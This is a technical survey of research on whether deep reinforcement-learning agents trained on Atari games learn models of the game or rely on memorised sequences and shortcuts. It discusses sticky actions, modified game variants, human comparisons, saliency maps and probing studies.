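An agent can also score well without looking at the screen. The Atari 2600 has no source of random numbers, and the ALE originally started each game in the same state, so the same actions always led to the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used an agent called the Brute to demonstrate this problem. The Brute keeps a tree of all the histories it has been through, follows the one with the best score, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, under different evaluation rules, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

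The Brute stores what followed each action, so it is technically model-based. But its records cover only the histories it has already encountered and are useless once a game departs from those histories.

DQN's tests already made pure memorisation unlikely. The agent took a random action 5% of the time, or about 225 times in the 4,500 decisions of a five-minute game, so a fixed sequence of moves would soon go wrong. Other researchers used different safeguards, which made their scores hard to compare. In 2015 the DQN team also had the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start of each test episode. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic after these idle steps, and that in Freeway they make no difference.

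They proposed "sticky actions" as a common standard. At each frame, the environment ignores the agent's choice with probability ς and repeats the action it executed on the previous frame:

$$A_t=\begin{cases}a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma\end{cases}$$

The recommended value of ς is 0.25. If a memorised sequence switches between actions twenty times, the probability that every switch happens on the intended frame is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. An agent that reacts to the screen loses little, because a new action is delayed by only a third of a frame on average. It can also choose a different action during the delay. In Q\*bert, for example, an agent heading for the edge of a pyramid can switch to doing nothing and will usually stop in time.

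Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN on five games for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
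| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute beat DQN on Asterix and scored more than twice as much on Space Invaders. Sticky actions cut most of the Brute's score on every game but barely affected DQN's. DQN therefore doesn't depend on determinism to learn these games, and its policy must respond to what is on the screen. However, the DQN agents that played with sticky actions had also trained with them, so the scores don't show how an agent trained on the deterministic games would cope with sticky actions introduced only at test time.

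Machado and colleagues also recommended that episodes end only when the game is over, whereas DQN's training ended them at each lost life. They asked researchers to report average scores during training instead of the best policy's score, because reporting only the best hides unstable learning. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under Machado and colleagues' rules, its median score fell from the published 4.20% of the world record to 2.61%. That drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and DQN when both followed the same rules. Several rules changed at once, and most games had only one training run, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from sticky actions. Kapturowski and colleagues report similar results for MEME with and without sticky actions, so its scores are unlikely to depend on memorised sequences.

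Sticky actions change only the timing of an agent's moves. Researchers train a separate DQN, Agent57 or MEME network for each game, then test it on the same game, with the same colours, layout and rules. Machado and colleagues advised choosing an agent's settings on one group of games and evaluating it on another, but even then each network trains on the game it is tested on. As in Catch, a high score therefore doesn't rule out responses learned case by case.

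## Do trained agents still play well when the game is changed?

An agent that has learned its responses case by case should do badly when the cases change, even if the game gets no harder. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested DQN for this weakness. Many Atari games came with built-in variants that change the speeds, the sprites (the small pictures that represent objects) or what the player can see. The ALE supports 414 variants of 48 games. The games' designers made these variants to entertain people, not to make an agent look good or bad.

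Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default version of four games, with sticky actions throughout. Without training it further, they measured its average score over 100 episodes on nine variants (a zero-shot test). For comparison, they trained new DQN agents on each variant for the same number of frames. They also report the score of a policy that repeats the single best action. The table shows scores for five of the nine variants, averaged over five training runs.

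| Variant | DQN on the default game | Same DQN on the variant | New DQN trained on the variant | Best single action on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 4 | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, mode 1 | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1 | 698.8 | 258.9 | 753.6 | 192.6 |
| Breakout, mode 12 | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| HERO, mode 1 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across several lanes of traffic and scores a point for each crossing. Mode 4 uses the same sprites as the default game, but some cars speed up and slow down. DQN's score fell by half in this mode but was still twice that of a policy that only holds "up", so DQN kept some of its skill at dodging cars. Mode 1 adds buses and extra cars and makes all the traffic faster. DQN scored 0.2 there, far less than it would have scored by holding "up".

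Mode 1 of Space Invaders makes the player's shields slide from side to side. A DQN agent trained on the default game barely beat repeating the best single action in this variant. The variant isn't harder to learn, since a new DQN agent learned it as well as the default game. DQN agents transferred best to mode 12 of Breakout, which hides the bricks until the ball hits them but doesn't change how the ball and paddle look or move.

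HERO is a maze game. In the default version, which starts on level 1, the trained agent usually reached level 3 or 4. Mode 1 starts on level 5. Because level 5 adds few new mechanics, Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the agent memorised routes through the early mazes.

They also tested the Freeway agent on the variants after every 500,000 frames of training. In the two variants that use mode 1's traffic, its score rose and then fell. The agent was still improving at the default game while its score on these variants fell, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

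### Regularisation and relearning

Two standard remedies for overfitting are dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a penalty on large weights. With both, DQN's zero-shot score rose from 15.8 to 20.6 on mode 4 of Freeway and from 258.9 to 456 on mode 1 of Space Invaders, but fell from 43.4 to 31 on Breakout. On most variants, training from scratch still worked better than using the regularised agent without further training.

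The benefit was larger when Farebrother and colleagues continued training the transferred networks on the variants. After 10 million frames on mode 1 of Space Invaders, the regularised network scored 702, the unregularised one 618 and a new network 204. On mode 1 of Freeway, the corresponding scores were 20.2, 2.9 and 0. A network that fails a zero-shot test can therefore still have learned something useful for the changed game.

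What the trained network contains seems to differ between games. When the team kept only the three convolutional layers and reset the rest, the Space Invaders agent relearned almost as quickly, reaching 669 after 10 million frames. Those layers respond to patches of the screen, so they probably supplied general detectors for shapes and movement. In Freeway, the agent scored only 0.7 after 50 million frames under the same procedure, compared with 25.4 when the team kept the whole network. The later layers may have contributed little more than a habit of moving up. Farebrother and colleagues suggest this explanation for their unregularised agent, because a chicken that tends to go up reaches the far side more often and so finds rewards to learn from. Neither result requires the networks to hold transition information.

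### Altered versions of Breakout and Amidar

*Schema Networks* (Kansky et al., 2017) compared a model-based system with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a model-free agent that adjusts its policy directly, on altered versions of Breakout. The model-based system, called a schema network, learns explicit rules about how objects affect one another and reasons backward from a goal to choose its actions. Both agents trained on the standard game, then played versions with changes such as a raised paddle or a wall in the middle of the screen. The schema network transferred better, which may be partly because it received descriptions of the objects, while A3C had to work from images.

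In their 2018 paper, *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty and colleagues studied agents trained to play Amidar, a game in which the player covers the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. They distinguished between states an agent reaches by following its own policy, states it could reach only by acting differently, and states the game can't produce. They found that deep Q-networks made poor decisions in states that differed only slightly from the ones they normally reached, even though the researchers hadn't chosen those states to make the agents fail.

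The states that an agent could have reached by acting differently are especially informative tests, because they involve no new rules or sprites. If an agent chose its moves in Amidar using an accurate model of the game, that model would still be accurate in these states. A policy learned from the agent's usual experience would not necessarily play well in them.

### HackAtari and the human comparison

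The built-in variants include only changes that the original designers made. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) creates new variants by editing the console's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, for example, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Other cells control how the cars move.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used such edits mainly to simplify games or change their appearance. People also struggle when a game gets harder, so a drop in an agent's score there is hard to interpret. But a competent player should do at least as well on an easier version as on the original.

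The researchers tested six agents that play from screen images. Four estimate values: DQN, two of its variants (M-DQN and i-DQN), and C51, which predicts the probability of each total reward, as Rainbow does. The other two, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and IMPALA, adjust the policy directly. The researchers trained PPO themselves and used networks trained by other groups for the other five. All six had trained only on the original games, typically for 200 million frames. Each then played 30 episodes of every version, with sticky actions. The detailed results cover 32 variations of 17 games, although the paper also gives the number of variations as 30.

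In the human study, 160 people each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a modified version for another 15, with a bonus for high scores. The researchers excluded people who had technical trouble or stopped playing, which left 128, though the paper also gives a figure of 134. Each entry below gives the score on the original game, then the score on the modified one.

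| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: player becomes a paint roller | 867 → 71 | 1,215 → 205 | 115 → 360 |
| Asterix: player becomes Obelix | 10,212 → 3,812 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
| Bank Heist: police cars replace two banks | 1,064 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Bowling: only the top two pins | 34 → 41 | 45 → 62 | 110 → 192 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
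| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes in new positions | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Pong: opponent stands still after a return | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
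| River Raid: restricted firing | 14,030 → 757 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders: shields shifted | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Star Gunner: no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

DQN outscored the human participants on 14 of the 15 original games but on only two of the modified ones. The participants improved on every game except Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

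Delfosse and colleagues measure the change after subtracting the score of random play on each version. DQN lost more than 80% of its performance on 13 games. IMPALA was more robust, but lost more than half on ten. One of those ten appears to be Bowling. IMPALA's raw score rose on the modified version, but it fell further behind random play, which scored 63 on the original and 90 on the modified version in the study's measurements. The other nine drops are clear from the raw scores.

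Agents did benefit from some simplifications. When the researchers stopped the flying enemies in Star Gunner from moving, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031, and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106.

The comparison with humans favours people in several ways. All participants played the modified game after the original, and no group continued with the original instead, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Participants could also adapt during their 15 minutes on the modified version, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. Before playing, participants read a page explaining the game's objective and how to score, which an agent has to infer from rewards. The human estimates are also imprecise because each game had fewer than nine participants on average. For Breakout, the 95% interval for people runs from 3 to 14 points on the original and from 4 to 19 on the modified version.

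None of this explains why DQN's scores collapsed, but the human results show that most of these versions are playable and that a beginner who knows the goal can usually do as well on them as on the originals.

### The Pong shortcut

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues summarise research showing that agents trained on Pong had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In the original game, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. When researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents could no longer catch the ball.

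Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice, hadn't revealed the problem. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, as an observer would expect from an agent that understood the game.

To create the modified version, the researchers had to find the memory cell that controls the opponent's paddle. Two cells hold its position, but the game overwrites one of them at every step, so only changes to the other have any effect. Their program compares the ball's position on successive steps to tell which way it is moving. While the ball is heading toward the agent, the program keeps the opponent's paddle at the height where it last hit the ball. After the agent returns the ball, the opponent moves normally again.

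The change doesn't affect the ball's movement or the agent's controls, and it makes the opponent easier to beat. An agent that followed the ball should win by at least as much as before. Instead, DQN's typical score fell from 19 to −15, roughly from winning 21–2 to losing 6–21. In the 2024 tests, PPO's score fell from 16 to −12.6. A PPO agent trained on the modified game from the start scored 18.1, so the same kind of network can learn to play the modified game well.

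IMPALA's score dropped only from 9 to 6, so model-free training on Pong doesn't always produce the shortcut. DQN also still scored above random play (about −20.6), so it may not have relied on the opponent alone.

A low score doesn't fully identify the cue an agent uses. In normal play, the opponent's paddle rarely stands still while the ball crosses the screen, so the unfamiliar combination might disrupt the network in some other way. A more direct test would replay the same ball path with the opponent's paddle frozen at several heights. If the agent's paddle went to a different height each time, the agent would be following the opponent.

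A confirmed shortcut would show that the agent's choices depend on a relationship that holds in the original game but not in the modified one. It wouldn't show that the agent has no model of the original game, because the opponent does follow the ball there and an accurate model would include that regularity.

### Training on many levels

Poor transfer might be a result of training on one fixed game rather than a limit of model-free learning. In the original game of Pong, following the opponent can earn about as much reward as following the ball, so training does little to make the agent rely on the ball, the cue that would still work after a change.

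If the reply is right, more varied training should improve transfer. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on sets of different sizes and test them on new levels. Agents trained on small sets did much better on their training levels than on new ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew.

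They later found the same pattern in Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels. Agents trained on a few hundred levels often scored much lower on new ones, and some games needed thousands of training levels to close the gap. These agents were model-free, so the results support the reply that the same kind of algorithm transfers better when its training is more varied.

This experiment is hard to repeat with the built-in Atari variants, because the ALE has fewer than ten per game on average. Procgen tests a narrower kind of transfer than a modified Atari game does. A new CoinRun level rearranges familiar obstacles under the same physics, so success on it doesn't show that an agent could cope with a change in how objects move.

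Training on more levels also doesn't help if every level shares the same misleading regularity. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels that always had the coin at the far end, then moved the coin elsewhere. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they often ignored the coin and went to the end. During training, getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The error became less common when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

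This agent could clearly handle the game's physics, platforms and obstacles. It would still have failed a test that measured only how many coins it collected, because it was pursuing something other than coins.

### Can failure show that an agent has no model?

*JAXtari* (2026), which presents a new version of the ALE built for this kind of modification, attributes high Atari scores largely to shortcut learning. The results above support that view for DQN and PPO, at least in some games. However, they don't show that these agents have no model. An agent with a model could also fail because it misreads the new images, because it never learned the behaviour that the changed game requires, or because its model is accurate only for the original game.

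Changes in colour mostly test image recognition. DQN's input contains only brightness, so recolouring an object can make it brighter or darker, or hide it against the background. When Delfosse and colleagues turned the paddle and ball red in Breakout, the score of a PPO agent trained on ordinary images fell from 391 to 4. A second PPO agent, trained on simplified images that show objects as plain shapes without their colours, scored 259 on the original game and 256 on the recoloured one. In River Raid, a change of colours cut the first agent's score from 16,186 to 368, while the second agent's score went from 7,958 to 7,850. Both agents used the same learning algorithm, so the first agent's failure most likely came from misreading the screen. It provides almost no evidence of whether the agent had learned how the ball moves.

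The simplified images didn't solve every problem. The agent that used them scored 0 in Freeway with all the cars stopped, compared with 33 in the original game. It also scored 0 in versions of Kangaroo and Seaquest without enemies. In Pong with the opponent frozen, it scored 12, far better than the ordinary agent's −15. But another PPO agent, which received the objects' positions as a list of numbers, scored −20 on the same test. An agent can therefore depend on the wrong object even when it doesn't have to find the objects in an image.

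To find out whether an agent fails because it never learned the required behaviour, researchers can train a new agent on the modified game. Delfosse and colleagues did this with PPO in 2024, using three training runs of 10 million frames each:

| Game and change | PPO on the original | Same PPO on the modified game | New PPO trained on the modified game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
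| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Freeway: all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

A new agent could learn what the transferred agent failed to do in the first five games, but it scored nothing in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong. Removing the enemies and barrels makes it easy for a person to walk to the end of the level, but it may also remove the rewards an agent would find along the way. A PPO agent in Kangaroo can earn points by punching monkeys without ever learning to reach the joey it's supposed to rescue. Once the monkeys are gone, a perfect model of how the kangaroo moves wouldn't help an agent that had never learned where the remaining points are.

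The same problem affects Seaquest without enemies, where a player has to score by rescuing divers. People did well in these versions partly because they knew the objective. To test whether an agent knows the game's dynamics, researchers need a modified game that still rewards the same behaviour. Pong with a frozen opponent and Freeway with stopped cars both qualify, because the player still has to hit the ball or cross the road.

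A model that was accurate only for the original game would produce errors when the game changed. Suppose a Freeway agent predicts each car's next position by assuming that the car keeps its current speed. This works in the default game, but in mode 4 the cars change speed and the agent steps into their path. An agent with no model could make the same mistakes, so DQN's drop from 31.4 to 15.8 is consistent with either a model that has become wrong or no model.

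The stopped cars are a better test of this rule, because it still holds at a speed of zero, where it predicts that a car will be in the same place on the next step. DQN nevertheless scored 0, which is evidence that it didn't choose its moves with a general rule of motion. The evidence isn't conclusive, because DQN had never seen a road full of stationary cars and might have misread the scene before any such rule could apply.

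The best evidence would come from games that keep the sprites, rules and goal but put the agent in situations it doesn't normally reach. Witty and colleagues describe such states, which an agent can reach only by acting differently, and deep Q-networks (DQNs) did badly in similar ones. Moving the shields in Space Invaders comes close to this kind of test. Shifting them by one position cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and shifting them by three cut it to 475. IMPALA's score fell less, from 11,514 to 10,415 and 8,252 for the same shifts. The rules for missiles and aliens were unchanged, so DQN's decline is hard to attribute to an outdated model. More likely, its responses were tied to the exact layout of the screen.

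Such results are evidence against decision-time planning with an accurate and general model, but they don't show that DQN's network lacks information about states or even transitions. For example, a network could represent the ball's position and predict where it will land, but still choose a bad action because it also relies on a misleading cue. Success would be more informative than failure, because a theorem shows that agents able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a model. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent that fails to adapt has no model.

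Researchers could also learn more by recording an agent's mistakes and not only its score. For example, HackAtari can make the ball drift in Breakout. If the paddle consistently went to where the ball would have landed without the drift, the agent would be responding as though the old dynamics still applied. Erratic movements would suggest that the unfamiliar screen had disrupted the network more generally. Even a consistent error wouldn't prove that the agent was predicting the ball's path, since it could have learned a separate response to each situation.

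## What do Atari agents' networks represent about the game?

When an agent fails on a modified game, we can't tell from its score whether its network held accurate information about the original. Researchers have looked for that information in the networks. Some of the earliest work examined DQN, but much of the rest concerns agents that adjust a policy directly, such as A3C and PPO.

### A map of DQN's activations

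Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, trained DQN on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each game, they recorded the 512 activations in the layer before the output on 120,000 screens. They then used t-SNE to arrange the screens as points on a flat map, where screens with similar activations lie close together. To interpret the map, they coloured the points by facts about the game, such as the ball's position or the submarine's remaining oxygen.

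In Breakout, the map has one region for screens from before DQN finished its tunnel and another for screens from after. Groups within the first region differ in the ball's position and direction: toward the tunnel, on the right, or back down after hitting bricks. Groups within the second differ in whether the ball is above or below the bricks. Play moved from the first region to the second at a single point on the map, when DQN completed the tunnel.

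One small group of screens came from an emulator bug that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. DQN gave these screens high values, as it did other screens with the ball behind the wall. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the representation reflects the game's dynamics and not only its pixels. A simpler explanation is that learning to predict points would be enough to set these screens apart. A ball behind the wall earns many points however it got there, and DQN's Q-values are a linear function of these 512 activations, so screens with very different Q-values must have different activations.

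The Seaquest map reflects more than DQN's value estimates. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface for air, but surfacing without a rescued diver costs a life. The map separates screens with a collected diver from those without one, although a collected diver didn't raise DQN's value estimate. DQN surfaced for air after collecting a diver and otherwise stayed just below the surface, so the difference in activations probably affected its choice of action. This is good evidence that the network represents information about the game's state, but it isn't evidence of prediction, because a few pixels on the screen show whether the submarine has a diver.

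In a companion paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (2016), the same researchers claim that DQN learns a model of the game although it isn't trained to. They cite a principle from control theory that a system solving a control task must contain a part that can predict the dynamics. To find DQN's model, they grouped the screens on the map into 15 to 25 clusters, using each screen's two map coordinates and DQN's estimate of its value. Their method favoured clusters that kept consecutive screens together. They then counted how often play moved from each cluster to each of the others, which gave them a table of transition probabilities. The values they computed from this table were close to DQN's own. None of 10,000 models with randomly assigned clusters did better on any of their criteria.

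But the table's transition probabilities come from recorded games, and only the clusters come from DQN's network. The table describes how the game unfolds when DQN plays it, so it can't predict what would happen after an action that DQN avoids. Using DQN's value estimates to form the clusters also made agreement with those estimates more likely. Random clusters are a weak baseline, and clusters built from an untrained network's activations or from the screens would have shown how much DQN's training contributed.

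Baram and colleagues also used their tables to predict which games would go badly. They made one table from high-scoring games and another from low-scoring games, and stopped a new game once it looked more like the low-scoring ones. The Breakout games they allowed to finish averaged 400 points, compared with 293 for all games. In Seaquest the averages were 6,780 and 5,641. The averages for finished games are higher because they exclude the stopped games, not because DQN played better. The result does show that DQN's activations and values, together with a record of past games, help to predict how a game will turn out.

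### Saliency maps

Zahavy and colleagues also made saliency maps for DQN, which show how sensitive its value estimate is to each pixel. In several games, the estimate was sensitive to the displayed score. They suspected this might explain why agents of the time got stuck at about 450 points in Breakout, roughly the value of the first wall of bricks. The screen looks the same with the second wall as with the first, except for the score. To check this, they suggested training an agent that can't see the score.

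Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a different method on A3C agents. They blurred a small patch of the current frame, ran the network again and measured how much the output changed. If π(I) is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible actions on frame I, and I′ is the frame with a blur at position (i, j), the saliency of that position is

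$$S(i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I)-\pi(I')\rVert^{2}$$

Suppose the network gives "up" a score of 2.0 and "down" a score of 0.5, and blurring the ball changes these to 1.4 and 0.9. The saliency at the ball is ½(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.26. The researchers repeated this calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction to make a map. They made a second map the same way for the network's estimate of the state's value.

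In Space Invaders, the policy's saliency map highlighted a particular alien before the agent shot at it, and the value map highlighted the alien just before the reward arrived. The agent seemed to be choosing targets rather than firing indiscriminately. In Breakout, the value map suddenly highlighted the far left of the wall and continued to do so for about 70 frames while the agent dug its tunnel.

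The Pong result is harder to interpret. The agent beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the ball approached the agent's paddle, the map highlighted the paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism by carrying out a precise series of actions.

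However, their A3C agents have a recurrent network, like R2D2's, and the method blurs only the current frame. If the network had already stored the ball's position and speed, blurring the ball for one frame would change little. The same map could therefore come from an agent that replays memorised moves or from one that tracks the ball internally. Blurring the ball in every frame from when the opponent hits it would help to distinguish the two, because only the agent that tracks the ball would miss.

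Saliency maps can expose a shortcut when it is obvious enough. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert agent, using frames with added pixels at the top that encoded the expert's most likely move. The maps helped people without expertise in machine learning recognise agents that did well for the wrong reasons. However, in the Pong experiments with a hidden or altered opponent, importance maps did not reveal the problem.

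Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object to how researchers use these maps. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Only three had additional or more direct experimental evidence. In one of the 46, Zahavy and colleagues claim that DQN noticed a diver in Seaquest but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove such a claim.

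Researchers have proposed testing explanations based on saliency maps by changing the game and checking whether the map changes as the explanation predicts. In one example, they used an A2C agent, a close relative of A3C, on a version of Breakout that lets researchers edit the game's state. In one frame, the map strongly highlighted a tunnel in the bricks, which might suggest that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers then mirrored the bricks, and in one case the ball and paddle too. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel, but it didn't.

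This is evidence against a general concept of a tunnel, but the network may still hold information about tunnels where the agent usually digs them. This is plausible because Atrey and colleagues' agent has the same kind of convolutional network as DQN. Its filters respond to a gap in the bricks wherever it appears, but the next layer has separate weights for each part of the screen. Detecting a tunnel on the unfamiliar side therefore depends on weights that training may never have adjusted for tunnels. DQN's trouble with shifted shields in Space Invaders could have a similar cause.

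### Probes and the console's memory

Probes allow more precise claims than maps, but they need correct labels for every screen. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, which hold facts such as the positions of objects, the score and the number of lives. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) used commented versions of the games' code to work out what many of these bytes mean. The resulting tool, AtariARI (Atari Annotated RAM Interface), provides labels for 22 games. Pong has six labels, including the positions of the ball and both paddles. Breakout has 35, most of them for individual bricks.

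For each label, the researchers trained a linear probe on 35,000 frames to predict which of the 256 possible byte values was correct. They scored the probes with F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect probe. They removed test frames that also appeared in the training set and excluded labels that hardly varied.

Most of their paper concerns networks that learn from screens without reward, but an appendix reports probes of PPO agents trained for 50 million frames. Every probe in the table below used frames from the PPO agents' games. The untrained network has random weights, and the next-frame network learned to predict the following image. The last network learned the labels directly, so its results show roughly what the architecture can achieve.

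| Game | PPO's game score | Most common value | Untrained network | PPO network | Next-frame network | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 580 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Freeway | 33.5 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Seaquest | 1,620 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
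| Space Invaders | 2,893 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Mean of 22 games | – | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The probes did worse on the PPO network than on the untrained one in 20 of the 22 games. They tied in Asteroids and did better on the PPO network only in Tennis. This means the PPO network had not learned a good deal about the state, even though its score of 0.27 is well above the 0.11 from guessing the most common value. The random filters of an untrained network already pass on much of what is in the image.

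The probe scores don't track how well an agent plays, so they also don't show that PPO agents know less about the game than an untrained network. The Pong agent won by the maximum margin of 21 points, but its probes scored only 0.09, while the probes for the Tennis agent, which lost on average, scored 0.66.

One reason may be that the probes have to predict the exact value of a byte. A probe that puts the ball one pixel too high scores no better than one that puts it at the wrong end of the screen. A Pong agent's choices depend mainly on whether the ball will pass above or below its paddle. Its network can combine the positions of the ball and paddle into that one fact and discard the rest. Training on reward also doesn't push the network to keep details that don't affect the agent's choices. In Montezuma's Revenge the agent never found a reward, which may be why the probes could read almost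 nothing about the state from its network.

Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and say that other agents need testing. The results concern PPO, not DQN, and cover only state information. The networks received one frame at a time, so their input didn't show the ball's velocity. A probe might find more in DQN's network, which receives four stacked frames.

### Networks trained to predict frames

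The next-frame network can be compared with the PPO network because it has the same convolutional architecture and its probes used the same frames. Its mean probe score was twice that of the PPO network, and in Pong it scored 0.67 against PPO's 0.09. To predict an image, a network has to encode where objects are, whether or not they matter for the game score.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026), Zhang used probes to test how two larger systems, IRIS and DIAMOND, represent the things in frames of Breakout and Pong. Both systems belong to model-based agents and are trained to predict frames. IRIS compresses each image into 16 codes and predicts the codes of later images with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. DIAMOND produces the next image by gradually removing noise.

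Each of Zhang's probes estimates a number, such as the ball's column, and is scored by R², the share of the variation in that number that the probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. The table gives the best layer's results on Breakout.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
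|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can recover the paddle and the score from raw pixels, so its near-perfect results for them don't show what IRIS and DIAMOND learned. The probe results for the trained models differ from those for the baselines only on the ball's position. The raw-pixel result for the ball, −1.31, is so far below zero that it suggests the probe fitted accidental patterns in its training frames. It doesn't mean that the ball's position is missing from the image.

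In Pong, linear probes for the ball scored 0.97 on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND, perhaps because the screen is simpler. These results don't show where the prediction takes place in either game. In Breakout, probes for the ball's column scored 0.83 on the part of IRIS that compresses single images and only 0.85 on the transformer that makes the predictions. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly handles change over time, which probes for a single frame can't measure well. A position probe can therefore miss most of what a network has learned about dynamics, even when the network does predict them.

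DIAMOND also shows that a linear probe can miss information. At one of its later layers, a linear probe for the ball's column scored −0.27, while a small nonlinear probe scored 0.91. Anand and colleagues tested the PPO networks only with linear probes, which may have missed information there too.

Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations in the direction that the probe associated with a given fact. Larger pushes changed the predicted codes more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations, but reports no comparison with random directions, and larger pushes in almost any direction might disturb the predictions more. The evidence would be more convincing if shifting the ball's encoded position to the right moved the ball to the right in the predicted image.

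### How much does DQN's score require?

If agents can play well while probes find little information in their networks, perhaps good play requires less information than it seems to. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016) investigated this in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* by giving a model-free agent fixed features in place of DQN's network. The agent's Q-value for an action is a weighted sum of the features present on the screen, so it has no hidden layers to compute further information.

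The first set of features records which colours appear together and at what distance, wherever they are on the screen. One feature might mean "there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel". A second set compares the current screen with the one five frames earlier, which captures movement. In the final version, Blob-PROST, the features refer to connected patches of colour, a rough substitute for objects.

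Information about movement helped in 40 of 49 games. In Pong, this information raised the average margin of victory from 10.9 points to 18.9, and the final version reached 20.1. In Breakout, the three versions scored 7.1, 15.0 and 46.7.

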